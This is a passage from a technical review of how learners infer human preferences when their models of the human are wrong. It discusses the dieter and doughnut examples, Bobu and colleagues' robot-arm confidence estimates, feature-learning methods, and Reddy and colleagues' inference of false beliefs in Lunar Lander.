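Each change singles out one explanation. The detour reveals temptation only in a dieter who knows her own weakness. A naive dieter takes the short road, as a doughnut lover does, so the nearer shop is needed to tell those two apart.

Every test also allows new explanations. Someone who walks to the second doughnut shop may not know about the first, or may like the second better. Someone who takes the longer road may be heading for the noodle shop, unaware that it is shut, and settle for the café when she gets there. People gave these explanations, among others, when Evans and colleagues asked them.

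### What people made of the walks

In the first of the paper's three experiments, 120 participants saw either the walk that ends in doughnuts or the one with the detour. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had already watched her choose the café twice. They then scored four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the first walk and avoiding it highest for the second, above a wish for variety or a liking for doughnuts or long walks. The design rules out ignorance and nearly rules out taste as explanations, so the experiment shows that people accept temptation when the alternatives are weak. People in a pilot study had come up with the explanations unprompted.

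The second experiment gave participants no information about the walker's tastes or knowledge. Thirty-one people explained the doughnut walk and 40 explained the detour, this time with the noodle shop closed. False beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation in both people's answers and the learner's calculations, and the same three explanations were strongest in both. Evans and colleagues attribute temptation's lower rank to the narrow range of utilities it needs. It works only when the café is worth between 7 and 15, so it loses probability to explanations that work for almost any utilities.

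In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks and judged which place the walker preferred. The result was 54% for the café, close to the learner's 59%. The paper takes this as evidence that people look past the count of visits, but the evidence is weak. If each person gave a single answer, 54% is 27 people out of 50, and the 7-point margin that the paper reports as a 95% interval is about one standard error. The 95% margin would be nearly 14 points, so the result is consistent with random guessing. The two figures also measure different things, since 59% is the learner's degree of belief that the walker prefers the café and 54% is the share of people who thought so.

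Nobody can check whether the learner was right about the walker, because she was fictional and the standard was agreement with human judges. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for further work. The experiments do show that people's preferred explanation depends on what they have been told about her knowledge and past choices.

### How clean the case is

The learner's only error in this example is supposed to be a mistaken model of how the dieter makes decisions. That holds for the dieter who foresees temptation. She has no false beliefs, even about herself, and a learner that misreads her detour as a love of walking makes only one wrong assumption, about how she chooses.

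The naive dieter falsely believes she will walk past the door. Evans and colleagues treat this belief as part of her type as a planner, separate from her beliefs about the world. This is a reasonable modelling choice. But if her picture of the situation includes a forecast of her own later behaviour, that picture is wrong, and the same walk becomes partly a concept mismatch. The choice matters for what would help her, because a warning about what usually happens at the door would be new information to the naive dieter but not to the other dieter.

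Economists have also derived the hyperbolic discount curve for people who are perfectly patient but forecast poorly. Suppose the dieter can only estimate how good a future meal will be, and the variance of her error grows in proportion to the delay. If she is careful, she adjusts each estimate towards what she expects of meals in general, and adjusts it more when the estimate is noisier. If her general expectation is zero, she will on average value a meal that is really worth v at v ÷ (1 + k × delay), where k is the error variance added by each step of delay, divided by the variance of her general expectations. This is the same hyperbolic formula. On this account, she eats the doughnut because she can judge it exactly but undervalues the café meal, which she can only estimate. A taste of the soup at the right moment might change her mind, which it would not do if she were merely impatient.

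### The mistake model as the main problem

In 2017 Steinhardt and Evans, who did not sort such cases into kinds, warned that a learner may never detect that its model of a person is wrong. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that models her as enjoying boredom predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time, and one that models the goal correctly but gets small details wrong may predict less accurately. The first learner fails only when a shortcut appears, because it predicts that she will ignore it. Similarly, on a road with one doughnut shop, the hypothesis that the dieter likes doughnuts predicts her behaviour as well as the truth does.

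A harder example in the same essay is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse anyway. The hypothesis that he values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of imagined circumstances. Steinhardt and Evans argue that people still judge, from experience with addiction, that he may not value it, and that standard IRL would miss this even with unlimited data on his behaviour in such circumstances. They mention giving more weight to choices that people make after reflection, but say it remains difficult to turn this into a workable and safe algorithm.

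Christiano (2015) had put the difficulty more generally in a post on what he calls the easy goal inference problem. Given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, the task is to find any reasonable approximation of what she wants. He considered this problem wide open. A perfect model of her behaviour only lets a system imitate her. To do better than she does, the system has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, so he writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought". He doubted that describing human imperfections is any easier than describing human behaviour in full. A learner also can't choose between error models by their accuracy, since two of them can predict the same behaviour and disagree about which parts are mistakes. He accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one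 place to another.

Christiano's table would cover what the dieter does after seeing a lit sign in the café window, so it would expose a false belief about opening hours. It would also record that she orders the café meal if asked from four steps away and the doughnut if asked at the door, but it would give no reason to trust the first choice over the second. Evans and colleagues take her undiscounted utilities as her real preferences, which is why the café counts as the right answer in the tables above. Someone could reply that she enjoys doughnuts most when she is near them and that her earlier plan was the misjudgement. Most people would side with the plan, especially for a dieter, but that is a judgement about what is good for her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved the general result, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that behaviour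 alone cannot supply that judgement.

The difficulty bears on the one-problem view. Steinhardt and Evans group false beliefs with bad choices, as does Christiano, but the table shows that false beliefs and bad choices differ. A person who learns that the café is open usually agrees that she was wrong to think it closed, while a person who has eaten the doughnut may not agree that she made a mistake. This argument is the report's own, and it has exceptions, since some people defend their false beliefs and many regret eating the doughnut.

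### Later work on biases

Researchers have since modelled other biases one at a time, such as risk aversion and indifference between similar options. Others, including Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, have asked whether a learner could infer a person's biases from data. One obstacle to a general method is that "bias" covers different kinds of thing. *What are biases anyway*, an essay on toy models of biased agents, attributes the variety of such models to this. For the dieter, steep time discounting changes how much a meal counts, a false belief changes which meals seem available, and a habit might bypass the comparison between meals altogether.

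Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied bias in which options a person considers. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because she never notices a cheaper one with more peanuts. A robot that thinks she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In their simulations, people choose the best of the options they consider, and the robot uses the Boltzmann model throughout. The robot is wrong about which options they considered, so this is the same kind of mistake as in the example of the overlooked doors, although an observer might call the purchase an impulse buy, as people do with doughnuts.

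The newest work, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), drops the assumption that the person has settled into a pattern. It considers a demonstrator who is still learning how to act well, under two models. In one, her average shortfall against the best fixed way of acting shrinks towards zero. In the other, her behaviour converges on an optimal Boltzmann policy. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring her preferences and shows that guarantees are impossible for others. A newcomer who tries every restaurant before settling on the café fits this description. The naive dieter does not, if the café is what she wants, because she keeps going to the doughnut shop and falls short by the same amount on every walk.

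## A missing concept taken for noise: a robot arm

In the maze and doughnut shop examples, the researchers built in the learner's mistake, so they knew what it was. A robot in someone's kitchen has only the person's movements to go on. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee while people guide it by hand. Sometimes people care about something the robot cannot represent, such as the cup's distance from their body. This is a concept mismatch because the robot lacks a concept that the person is using. Bobu and colleagues detect it with the rationality coefficient β, which is part of the decision model, so their results also show whether concept mismatch and rationality misspecification affect behaviour in distinguishable ways.

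### Inferring weights and β together

The robot describes a path by three features: how much fast movement it contains, how far the cup is from the table along the way, and how far the cup intrudes into a zone around a laptop. The cost of a path is the sum of these features, weighted by θ. The robot's hypothesis space consists of the possible values of θ, so it contains no preference about anyone's body.

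The decision model is Boltzmann rationality applied to whole paths, so the person is more likely to choose a path with a lower cost. The robot learns β along with θ by holding a joint belief about them. For each path the person demonstrates, it multiplies its belief in every pair (θ, β) by the probability that pair gave to the path. Only the product of β and the weights affects the predictions, so Bobu and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector at 1, which makes values of β comparable across hypotheses. They allow 19 weightings and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and start with all 171 pairs equally likely. Summing over every possible path is infeasible, so they use a sample of 1,500, each the best path for some randomly drawn weights. They concede that this sampling method has no theoretical justification but report that it works in practice.

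### Why β falls

A simplified calculation, not taken from the paper, shows what happens when no weighting fits. Suppose half the paths keep clear of the laptop and the other half pass over it, which carries a penalty of 1. A person who cares only about the laptop then keeps clear with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β). If she keeps clear in a share p of her demonstrations, the best-fitting β is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), or 0 if p is a half or less.

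| Demonstrations out of 12 that keep clear of the laptop | Best-fitting β for "she cares about the laptop" |
|---|---|
| 12 | the highest value the robot allows |
| 11 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0 |

Now suppose the person cares only about keeping the cup away from her body, and that from where she stands, this has no bearing on whether the cup passes over the laptop. Her paths pass over the laptop about half the time, so the best-fitting β for the laptop hypothesis is about 0, as it is for every other feature the robot represents. At β = 0 the formula gives all paths the same probability whatever the weights, so the demonstrations don't change the robot's belief about the weights θ. A low β is also a sign that the robot's hypotheses fit her behaviour poorly.

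Someone who cares about the laptop, but guides the arm so clumsily that it passes over the laptop half the time, also avoids it on six paths out of twelve. If instead the person who cares about her body stands right behind the laptop, every path that avoids her avoids the laptop too. The robot then sees all twelve paths avoid the laptop and becomes certain, wrongly, that she cares about it.

### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

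Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people to guide a real seven-joint robot arm from the upper shelf of a cupboard to just above a table, past a laptop. The robot used the same three features throughout, and only the instructions and the person's position changed.

| Instruction | Does the robot represent the feature? | Result from one demonstration | Result from all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | yes | high β on the right weights for 10 of the 12 | right weights, β about 1 |
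| Keep the cup away from your body | no | low β for every weighting | lower still |
| Keep the cup away from your body, standing elsewhere | no, but avoiding the body often means avoiding the laptop | high β on the laptop for some paths, low β for others | low β, with the laptop slightly ahead |
| Keep the cup close to the table | yes, under a definition people do not share | several weightings, no clear peak | right weights, fairly high β |

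When the robot had the right feature, two people still let the cup come too close to the laptop. Their demonstrations lowered the best-fitting β from 100, the top of the range, to about 1, although the right weighting remained clear. In the calculation above, β drops with similar suddenness when the number of good paths falls from 12 to 10. So ordinary clumsiness also lowers β, even when the robot has every concept it needs.

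The two experiments about the person's body differ only in where she stood. From the new position, some people's paths happened to stay well away from the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Others took the shortest way round their own body and ignored the laptop, and for them the robot had low confidence in every weighting. Bobu and colleagues call the failure a clear limitation of their method. They also observe that a robot misled in this way still finds an acceptable path using the wrong feature, but this holds only until somebody moves the laptop.

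The robot measures distance to the table, which looks like a shared concept, by adding up the cup's height at every point of the path. Its ideal path therefore drops to the tabletop at once and slides along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is much worse by the robot's measure. If the cup starts 50 centimetres up and the path has ten equal steps, a steady descent scores 50 + 45 + … + 0 = 275, more than five times the 50 for an immediate drop.

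Bobu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of giving a good demonstration for an unintuitive feature. But the participants may have accurately demonstrated their own idea of "close to the table", in which case their apparent noise came from a concept mismatch. Twelve demonstrations were enough for the robot to identify the table anyway, because the table was the closest match in its hypothesis space to what people meant.

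### Judging a push by its wasted effort

People also correct a robot while it is working, by pushing it rather than giving a full demonstration, and the robot has to respond immediately. The full joint inference is too slow for that, so Bobu and colleagues estimate how efficiently the push achieved the changes it caused in the known features. If a much smaller push would have produced the same changes, the person was probably trying to do something else.

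Let u be the push and u* the smallest push with the same effect on the known features. The excess effort is |u|² − |u*|². Under the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of the push's probability depends on β through two terms:

(k ÷ 2) × ln β − β × λ × excess effort

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and λ says how much she minds the effort. The first term rewards a high β and the second penalises it in proportion to the waste. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best estimate:

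β = k ÷ (2λ × excess effort)

With k = 2 and λ = 1, an excess of 0.1 gives β = 10 and an excess of 2 gives β = 0.5. Suppose only the downward part of a push changes the distance to the table. A push with one unit of downward force and an excess of 0.1 then leans about 18 degrees from the vertical, and the robot treats it as a request to stay lower. With the same downward force and an excess of 2, the push leans about 55 degrees. Someone shoving the arm away from her chest might easily push at that angle and lower the arm a little by accident.

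Under this formula, pushing twice as hard in the same direction quadruples the excess, so the estimate of β falls to a quarter, from 10 to 2.5 in the example. The estimate therefore depends on how hard a person pushes as well as how accurately, and a person who shoves the arm in alarm will look less rational than one who nudges it in the same direction.

The robot turns the estimate into a decision about how much to learn. Bobu and colleagues fitted one distribution of β to pushes that the known features explained and another to pushes that they did not. From these, the robot calculates how likely it is that a new push is explained, then scales its update:

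new weights = old weights − step size × w × change in the features

The factor w lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the probability that the known features explain the push. Earlier methods in effect fix w at 1, so they learn from every push, whatever its purpose.

### What the pushes showed

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), an earlier conference paper, introduced the method for corrections. It omits λ from the formula and reports the same data. Twelve people each pushed the arm to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from themselves or its angle. The robot did not learn during this stage. Afterwards, the researchers calculated what β would have been if the robot had represented different sets of features.

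The study's design is strong for testing which error lowers β, because the researchers scored the same pushes under different sets of features. The person's skill was therefore the same in both conditions, and only the robot's concepts varied. β was significantly higher when the robot represented the feature the person meant to correct (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017).

The effect is weaker as a signal that a robot could act on. The difference accounts for only about 2% of the variation in β that remains after allowing for other factors (a partial eta squared of 0.019, calculated from the published figures). Estimates for unexplained pushes clustered near 0, while those for explained pushes spread over a wide range. Bobu and colleagues attribute this spread to differences in how well people corrected the arm. A high β is therefore fairly good evidence that the robot has the right feature, but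 a low β could come from either a missing feature or a clumsy push.

A user study with 12 participants compared the adjustable robot with one that always learned in full. The four tasks varied whether the cup was too high or at the wrong angle, and whether the robot represented that feature. When the feature was missing, the adjustable robot ended up closer to the ideal path (p = 0.001) and its weights moved around less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, the study found no significant difference on either measure, though 12 people are too few to establish that the methods are equally good. Participants also rated the adjustable robot higher for avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.0046), but not for understanding how they wanted the task done. That fits the method, which keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson but does not teach it the missing feature.

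### One number for two failures

Between 2018 and 2020, Bobu and colleagues renamed β. They first called it the rationality coefficient and described a low value as detecting irrationality. In the later paper they call it situational confidence, the robot's confidence that its hypotheses can explain the input. The formula is the same apart from λ, but under the new name a low value means a fault in the robot's model rather than in the person. The new name is more accurate for the participants who were shielding their own bodies, because they had done nothing irrational.

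Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish between a hypothesis space that lacks the right objective and an incorrect Boltzmann model of how people choose. In this report's terms, β falls whether M̂ or D̂ is wrong. It would also fall if the person misjudged how the arm responds to a push.

The missing concept is taken for noise partly because β measures how much of the behaviour is unexplained, not whether the unexplained part has a pattern. Twelve people who keep the arm away from their own bodies leave the same region empty in every path, whereas clumsy people miss in different directions. A person looking at a plot of the paths would notice the empty region at once. This argument is the report's own, and it is limited because a steady bias also leaves a pattern. If a demonstrator's arm is tired, she will let the cup sag on every path, and a robot that represents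 the distance to the table will infer that she wants the cup low.

That tired arm resembles the laptop that stood in for the person's body. In both cases the robot wrongly explains the behaviour by a feature it knows, so β stays high and no warning appears. Bobu and colleagues call this perhaps the biggest limitation of their work, and they expect it to get worse as robots represent more features, because some hypothesis will nearly always fit. In the simplified setting, an unrelated feature will seem to matter in at least 10 of 12 paths by chance about 2% of the time. If the features are independent, a robot with 3 unrelated features has a 6% chance of finding at least one false match, and a robot with 50 has a 62% chance. Bobu and colleagues recommend more data and more varied data, and variety matters more here. In their experiment, paths that went round the person's body but did not avoid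 the laptop exposed the mistake, while twelve more paths like the misleading ones would only have reinforced it.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

Learning less from a puzzling push keeps the robot from making a mistake but doesn't make it better at the task. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) proposed that when the known features cannot explain a correction, the robot should request data about the missing feature instead of more demonstrations of the whole task. The person provides "feature traces" by moving the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly over the laptop to well away from it. A neural network then learns a quantity that declines along each trace. In their experiments, this took less human input than a method that learned a reward from raw positions, and the learned reward generalised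 better. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extended the idea to robots that learn from demonstrations, with the person teaching each feature separately before showing how to combine them.

Feature traces can contain the same correlations as demonstrations. Dragging the arm away from a laptop also takes it away from a cup beside the laptop. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, October 2026) proposes that the person move the objects instead. The robot replays a fixed motion while she rearranges a virtual scene until the motion is acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, only the object she moved can explain why it became acceptable.

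Ngui and colleagues tested the idea on a laptop with a cup next to it, where the robot only had to avoid the laptop. From movements of the arm, none of their models learned that only the laptop mattered, and all of them marked the area around both objects as one to avoid. When the edits moved the laptop away, a model built on the arm's position relative to each object came close to the true feature. Two more flexible models marked too wide an area, and the 2020 method failed to connect the feature to the laptop. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and have not yet run a user study, so the result shows what clean edits can separate, but not what people would do with a virtual kitchen.

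### Asking in words

In other work from 2026, the robot or the person describes the problem in words. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, which gives each feature its own β, addresses the reverse of the missing concept, where a person neglects some of the features on the robot's list. To find these, the robot measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which a planner did or did not optimise that feature. It then picks the set of features she most probably neglected and tells her which they are in a short explanation before asking for new demonstrations.

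The robot has to ask whether the person does not care about the laptop or forgot it, because a true weight of 0 and a β of 0 for that feature produce the same variation. In a study with 12 people and a real arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from the worst path to the best. Extra demonstrations without guidance made it slightly worse (−0.018), as did demonstrations given after people watched the robot's current attempt (−0.016).

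Much of this gain came from the weighting. When the researchers ignored the explanation in their calculations and trusted all demonstrations equally, the explained ones also made the reward worse (−0.017). When they gave extra weight to the named feature in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. The explanations did change what people did, though. People reported concentrating on the named feature, and their paths varied more on the others. They seem to have attended to the laptop partly at the expense of everything else.

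*Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026) assumes that a robot can detect which features a person has neglected, and studies how to resolve them with targeted questions about the person's preferences. Like the work on explanations, it also assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features. If the list lacks the feature that matters, the robot can ask about the wrong one. For example, when people steer the arm round their own bodies, its distance from the laptop will vary a great deal, so a robot without a feature for the body would tend to conclude that they had neglected the laptop, and ask about that.

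*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026) lets the person start the exchange by typing a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then edits the list of features. It can add a feature, widen one (from laptops to electronics) or drop one that no longer matters. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations as before. In seven grid-world tests, this method scored at least 0.91 out of 1, while a method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1. Twelve participants, who watched simulated robots and worked towards preferences set by the researchers, rated it better at understanding their intentions than both alternatives they tried. The paper notes that the language model's common sense works well for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones.

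Twelve demonstrations could not show the robot that a person's body matters, but she can tell it so by typing "keep it away from me". The instruction applies wherever she is standing and whatever else is on the table.

### If the person really was careless

All these remedies, except those for neglected features, are based on the assumption that the robot's concepts are at fault. But the robot might have every feature it needs, and the person's hand might have slipped.

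Learning less is then still the right response, mainly because it is the only remedy here that does not depend on knowing which error occurred, and because, as found earlier, overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. The robot's next action matters more. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person might stop and ask for clarification, while an assistive robot might dismiss the input and carry on. Carrying on does no harm if the push was a slip, but if the person pushed because the coffee was too close to her, it repeats what she objected to. Stopping takes a few seconds in either case, so it seems the better default near people and hot drinks.

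If a person's push was a mistake, asking her for a new feature could make things worse. She had no new feature in mind, and if she tries to show the robot where one is high and where it is low, the network will fit a feature to whatever she does. The robot will then learn a concept that she does not have. The interface should therefore let her answer that the push was a mistake. Scene edits carry a similar risk. The inference that only the moved object can explain the edit is sound if she moved the object she meant to move, but a slip would give the robot unusually clear evidence for the wrong object.

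The remedy in *Robots That Know What to Ask* is designed for an inattentive person, and it is a good one if she pays attention the second time. The robot does not check whether she does. It assigns a high β to the features it named because it named them, so if she is still distracted, it will rely on her input most for the features she is getting wrong. The study could not reveal this problem because participants heard all four aims of the task in advance and the robot always named the right feature in its explanation. Asking about preferences may leave less room for error, because choosing between two paths takes less dexterity than guiding an arm along one.

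Typed corrections have a different limitation, which the method's developers acknowledge. The method uses them to learn which features matter, but not how much. Suppose that the robot already represents the laptop, a person carelessly moved the arm over it in her demonstrations, and she now types "stay even further away from the laptop". Her correction adds nothing because the laptop is already among the features that matter, and its weight still comes from the careless demonstrations.

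A robot can sometimes tell which error it faces by asking the person to repeat the task from a different spot. In the coffee experiments, twelve demonstrations were enough to identify the laptop despite two stray paths, and the table despite everyone's gradual descents. No number of demonstrations from the same spot would have identified the person's body. The effects of mild carelessness average out, while a missing concept keeps β low, or its effect is attributed to a different known feature when the person moves. The test fails for the demonstrator with the tired arm because her cup sags wherever she stands.

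## Clumsiness or false belief: Lunar Lander

The person's inputs to the robot arm were hard to interpret partly because the robot did not know what the person wanted. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses a setting where the learner does know, the computer game Lunar Lander. The player has to land a small spacecraft between two flags using a main engine and two side thrusters. Beginners often crash even though they are trying to land, so their crashes must come from how they think the game works or how they choose their actions.

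Most models of poor play attribute it to random slips or a known bias such as impatience. Reddy and colleagues propose instead that players act sensibly on wrong beliefs about the physics. Their learner knows R, assumes that D is Boltzmann rationality, and infers M.

### Fitting beliefs to key presses

A program usually learns physics by recording what happens after each action. That record would show how the game works, but not what the player expected each key to do. The method has to infer her expectations from the keys she chose.

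It starts with a guess T̃ about her beliefs. For simplicity, suppose T̃ gives one expected next situation s′ for each situation s and key a. Since the learner knows the reward, it can calculate how good each key would look to someone with those beliefs:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′), where V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a)

This formula has the same form as the earlier one for the worth of an action, except that V allows for future slips. Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 turns these values into a probability for each key, and the learner adjusts the guess to make her recorded key presses as probable as possible. Each landing site has its own reward and so its own Q, but all the sites share one T̃, because moving the flags does not change what she thinks the keys do.

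Solving for Q again after every change to T̃ would take too long in a large game. Reddy and colleagues therefore adjust Q and T̃ together and add a penalty whenever the two don't satisfy the formula. They also assume that her beliefs stay fixed during the observed play, which they consider reasonable for someone who has practised but still finds the controls unintuitive.

### Why one target is not enough

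With a single target, the learner can explain any behaviour. If the player believes that every key leads to the target, any key she presses makes sense. The behaviour fits even better if she believes that, in each position, the key she pressed leads straight to the target and the others do not. The learner would therefore mistake random key presses for the result of strange beliefs about the controls.

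Reddy and colleagues recommend recording the same player with several targets. A simplified example, which is not in the paper, shows why. A player has four arrow keys, each of which moves her one square, and she may be wrong about which does what. When the target is on her left, she always presses "up", so she evidently believes that "up" moves her left and that the other keys do not. She might believe that each of the other three moves her right, up or down, which leaves 27 possible sets of beliefs. If she always presses "down" when the target is on her right, 4 remain, and the key she always presses for a target above her narrows them to 1. Several targets also reveal when a player is merely careless, because no single set of beliefs about the keys will fit all her presses well.

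The other remedy is a prior that assumes her beliefs are close to the real physics. Under this prior, she may mistake one key for another, but she cannot believe that a key does something no real key does, such as carrying her across the whole grid. This narrows the possibilities but does not remove the problem entirely. If the only target is on the left, she could still take every key for the "left" key, so more targets are also needed.

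### Simulated players

Reddy and colleagues first tried the method on simulated players with known false beliefs. Any square in a seven-by-seven grid could be the target, and the learner saw 1,000 attempts for each target it trained on. One player had the keys mixed up in the same way everywhere, and another had them mixed up differently in different squares. The inferred beliefs became more accurate with more training targets, and the consistent mix-up was much easier to learn. The prior helped with the consistent mix-up, but its effect on the other varied.

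In a second simulation, the arrow keys controlled a point's acceleration, but the player believed they set its velocity and that it had no inertia. The learner inferred this belief correctly. The researchers chose this error because people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how objects move through the air.

In a third simulation, the learner had to infer the reward of a player who was mistaken about what the keys did. Standard IRL, which assumes that she knows what they do, failed. When the learner first inferred her beliefs from tasks with known rewards and then used those beliefs in IRL, it recovered accurate rewards. Inferring rewards and beliefs together worked better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method. The joint learner in the maze with the overlooked shortcut had an easier task because it only had to choose between two construals.

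Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, inferred rewards and beliefs together. They describe animals as "rational but not optimal", meaning that an animal chooses best according to its own flawed model of the world. Their method recovered the rewards and beliefs of simulated animals in a task based on catching fireflies. The animals came from the same family of models that the learner searched, and they made no systematic errors in choosing. The result shows that joint inference can work under those assumptions, but not how often real animals meet them.

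### Twelve players and a helping hand

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander itself. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each played 45 rounds unaided and 45 with assistance, in an order that varied between players. The game has seven physical settings, including engine power and speed. The learner fitted a mixture of 100 random combinations of these settings to the players' actions. Game speed mattered far more than the other settings, and the speed that best fitted the players' actions was slower than the real one. At a slower speed, forces have less effect in each step, so people played as though gravity were weaker.

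The assistance translates what a player does into what she meant to do. When she presses a key, the program predicts the situation she expects and then performs the action that comes closest to producing it:

action performed = the a that minimises KL( T̃(· | s, key pressed) ‖ T(· | s, a) )

T is the real physics, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose a player thinks that a key moves her left when it actually moves her down. When she presses it, the program takes whatever action really moves her left. The program uses only the next step she expects, so it does not need information about her goal.

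Assistance raised the players' success rate (F(1,11) = 109.58) and lowered their crash rate (F(1,11) = 126.33), both with p below 0.0001. These figures imply that assistance accounts for about 91% of the variation in each player's results, apart from differences between players. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement that it carried out their actions rose from 4.83 to 5.50, but this change was not significant, so the players seem to have noticed the difference between what they pressed and what they meant. Even without help, they rated their understanding of the task at 6.42, which supports the assumption that the learner knew the players' goal.

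The program that helped each player had learned from earlier players' unaided flights. The researchers later fitted a model to each player's own flights and checked that it matched what the program had learned. The twelve players therefore seem to have shared one error, as people with the same misconception about gravity would.

### Slow physics or slow hands

People with the same reaction times would share an error too. With assistance, the spacecraft flew 30% slower on average, and players' actions rose from 18 a minute to 84. A spacecraft that responds more gently is easier for anyone to fly, including a player who knows the physics but can't press the keys fast enough. Unless she allows for her slow reactions, she will fire the engine too late, at what would be the right moment in a slower game, and the learner would infer that she believes the game is slow. The study compared assistance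 only with no assistance, so it cannot show whether slowing the spacecraft without a model of beliefs would have helped as much.

The learner could also mistake carelessness for a belief in slow physics, because it keeps β at 1 and so cannot account for careless play by lowering it. In a simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, the right key is worth 2 more than the wrong one at the real speed, and the formula predicts that a player with correct beliefs presses it 88% of the time. At half speed, if each key press matters half as much, the prediction is 73%. A player who knows the real speed but whose true β is 0.5 also presses the right key 73% of the time, so the learner would wrongly infer that she thinks the game runs at half speed. Her crashes would not show which explanation is right, because a spacecraft flown at random usually hits the ground too.

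Both objections are this report's own. Reddy and colleagues raise another possibility, that people know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too demanding. The physics the learner infers would then describe how players plan, but telling them the real physics would not help.

### Learning the way of deciding instead

Shah and colleagues also used tasks with known rewards, but their learner has the opposite job. It assumes the demonstrator knows the layout of each maze and attributes her departures from good play to the way she makes decisions. A neural network models her planning by predicting her actions from a maze and a reward. They trained the network on 7,000 sets of behaviour with known rewards, and the learner then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000.

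The demonstrators were simulated. One was optimal, one was short-sighted, two were hyperbolic discounters like the naive and sophisticated dieters, and two were over- or underconfident about the results of their moves. Each came in two versions, one that always took the action it judged best and one with Boltzmann noise. The score is the percentage of the possible reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards. The table gives averages calculated from the paper's detailed results.

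| Learner | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network that learns the planner from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Exact planner instead of a network | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

With the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98.1% and the learned planner 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is small compared with the loss from approximating a planner with a network. Their results support this only for demonstrators without noise. When the demonstrator's only fault was Boltzmann noise, the exact planner scored 8.7%, and the learned planner did better on average.

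Most of the learned planner's advantage came from the discounters. With noisy naive discounters it scored 98.5%, against 77.3% for the network that assumed Boltzmann choice. It did less well with overconfident demonstrators. It scored 82.1% when they had no noise, against 87.5% for the network that assumed optimal choice, and 79.2% when they were noisy, against 84.1% for the network that assumed Boltzmann choice.

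The overconfident demonstrator overestimates the probability of each move's most likely result, like a person with an illusion of control, so it walks close to dangerous squares. Shah and colleagues, like Chan and colleagues, count this false belief about the dynamics as a bias. The network can learn it because the network's weights include an estimate of how moves work. The learned decision procedure therefore contains a model of the world, and calling it a decision procedure reflects the researchers' assumptions.

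Accurate prediction does not show that a learner has found the right explanation either. One version of the network learned the planner and the rewards together, with no known rewards and no initial assumption that the demonstrator plays well. After the walls changed, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's moves, more than any other method, but recovered only 2.6% of the reward. The exact planner predicted 26% of the moves and recovered 98% of the reward.

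### Data that would separate the two

Knowing someone's goals rules out explanations based on values, but it does not always distinguish a false belief from a bias. Suppose a short path carries a 20% chance of slipping into a pit. Someone who believes the chance is 5% makes the same choices as someone who knows it is 20% but weighs it as if it were 5%. This is true for every target and reward, so we cannot tell the two apart however many known goals we observe them pursue.

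Telling them the true chance can distinguish the two explanations, just as mentioning the doors would in the courtyard example. So can asking for predictions. In Lunar Lander, an experimenter could switch off the engines and ask players when the spacecraft will hit the ground. Players who underestimate gravity would predict too late a time, while careless or slow-fingered players could still predict correctly. Pausing the game between key presses would help slow-fingered players much more than those who misunderstand the physics.

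Changing the environment is also informative, because a false belief about the gravity in one game should not matter in a game without gravity, while impatience should carry over. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and Reddy and colleagues assume that a person holds the same beliefs whatever the target. Recording one person in several games, each with several known goals, would test both assumptions.

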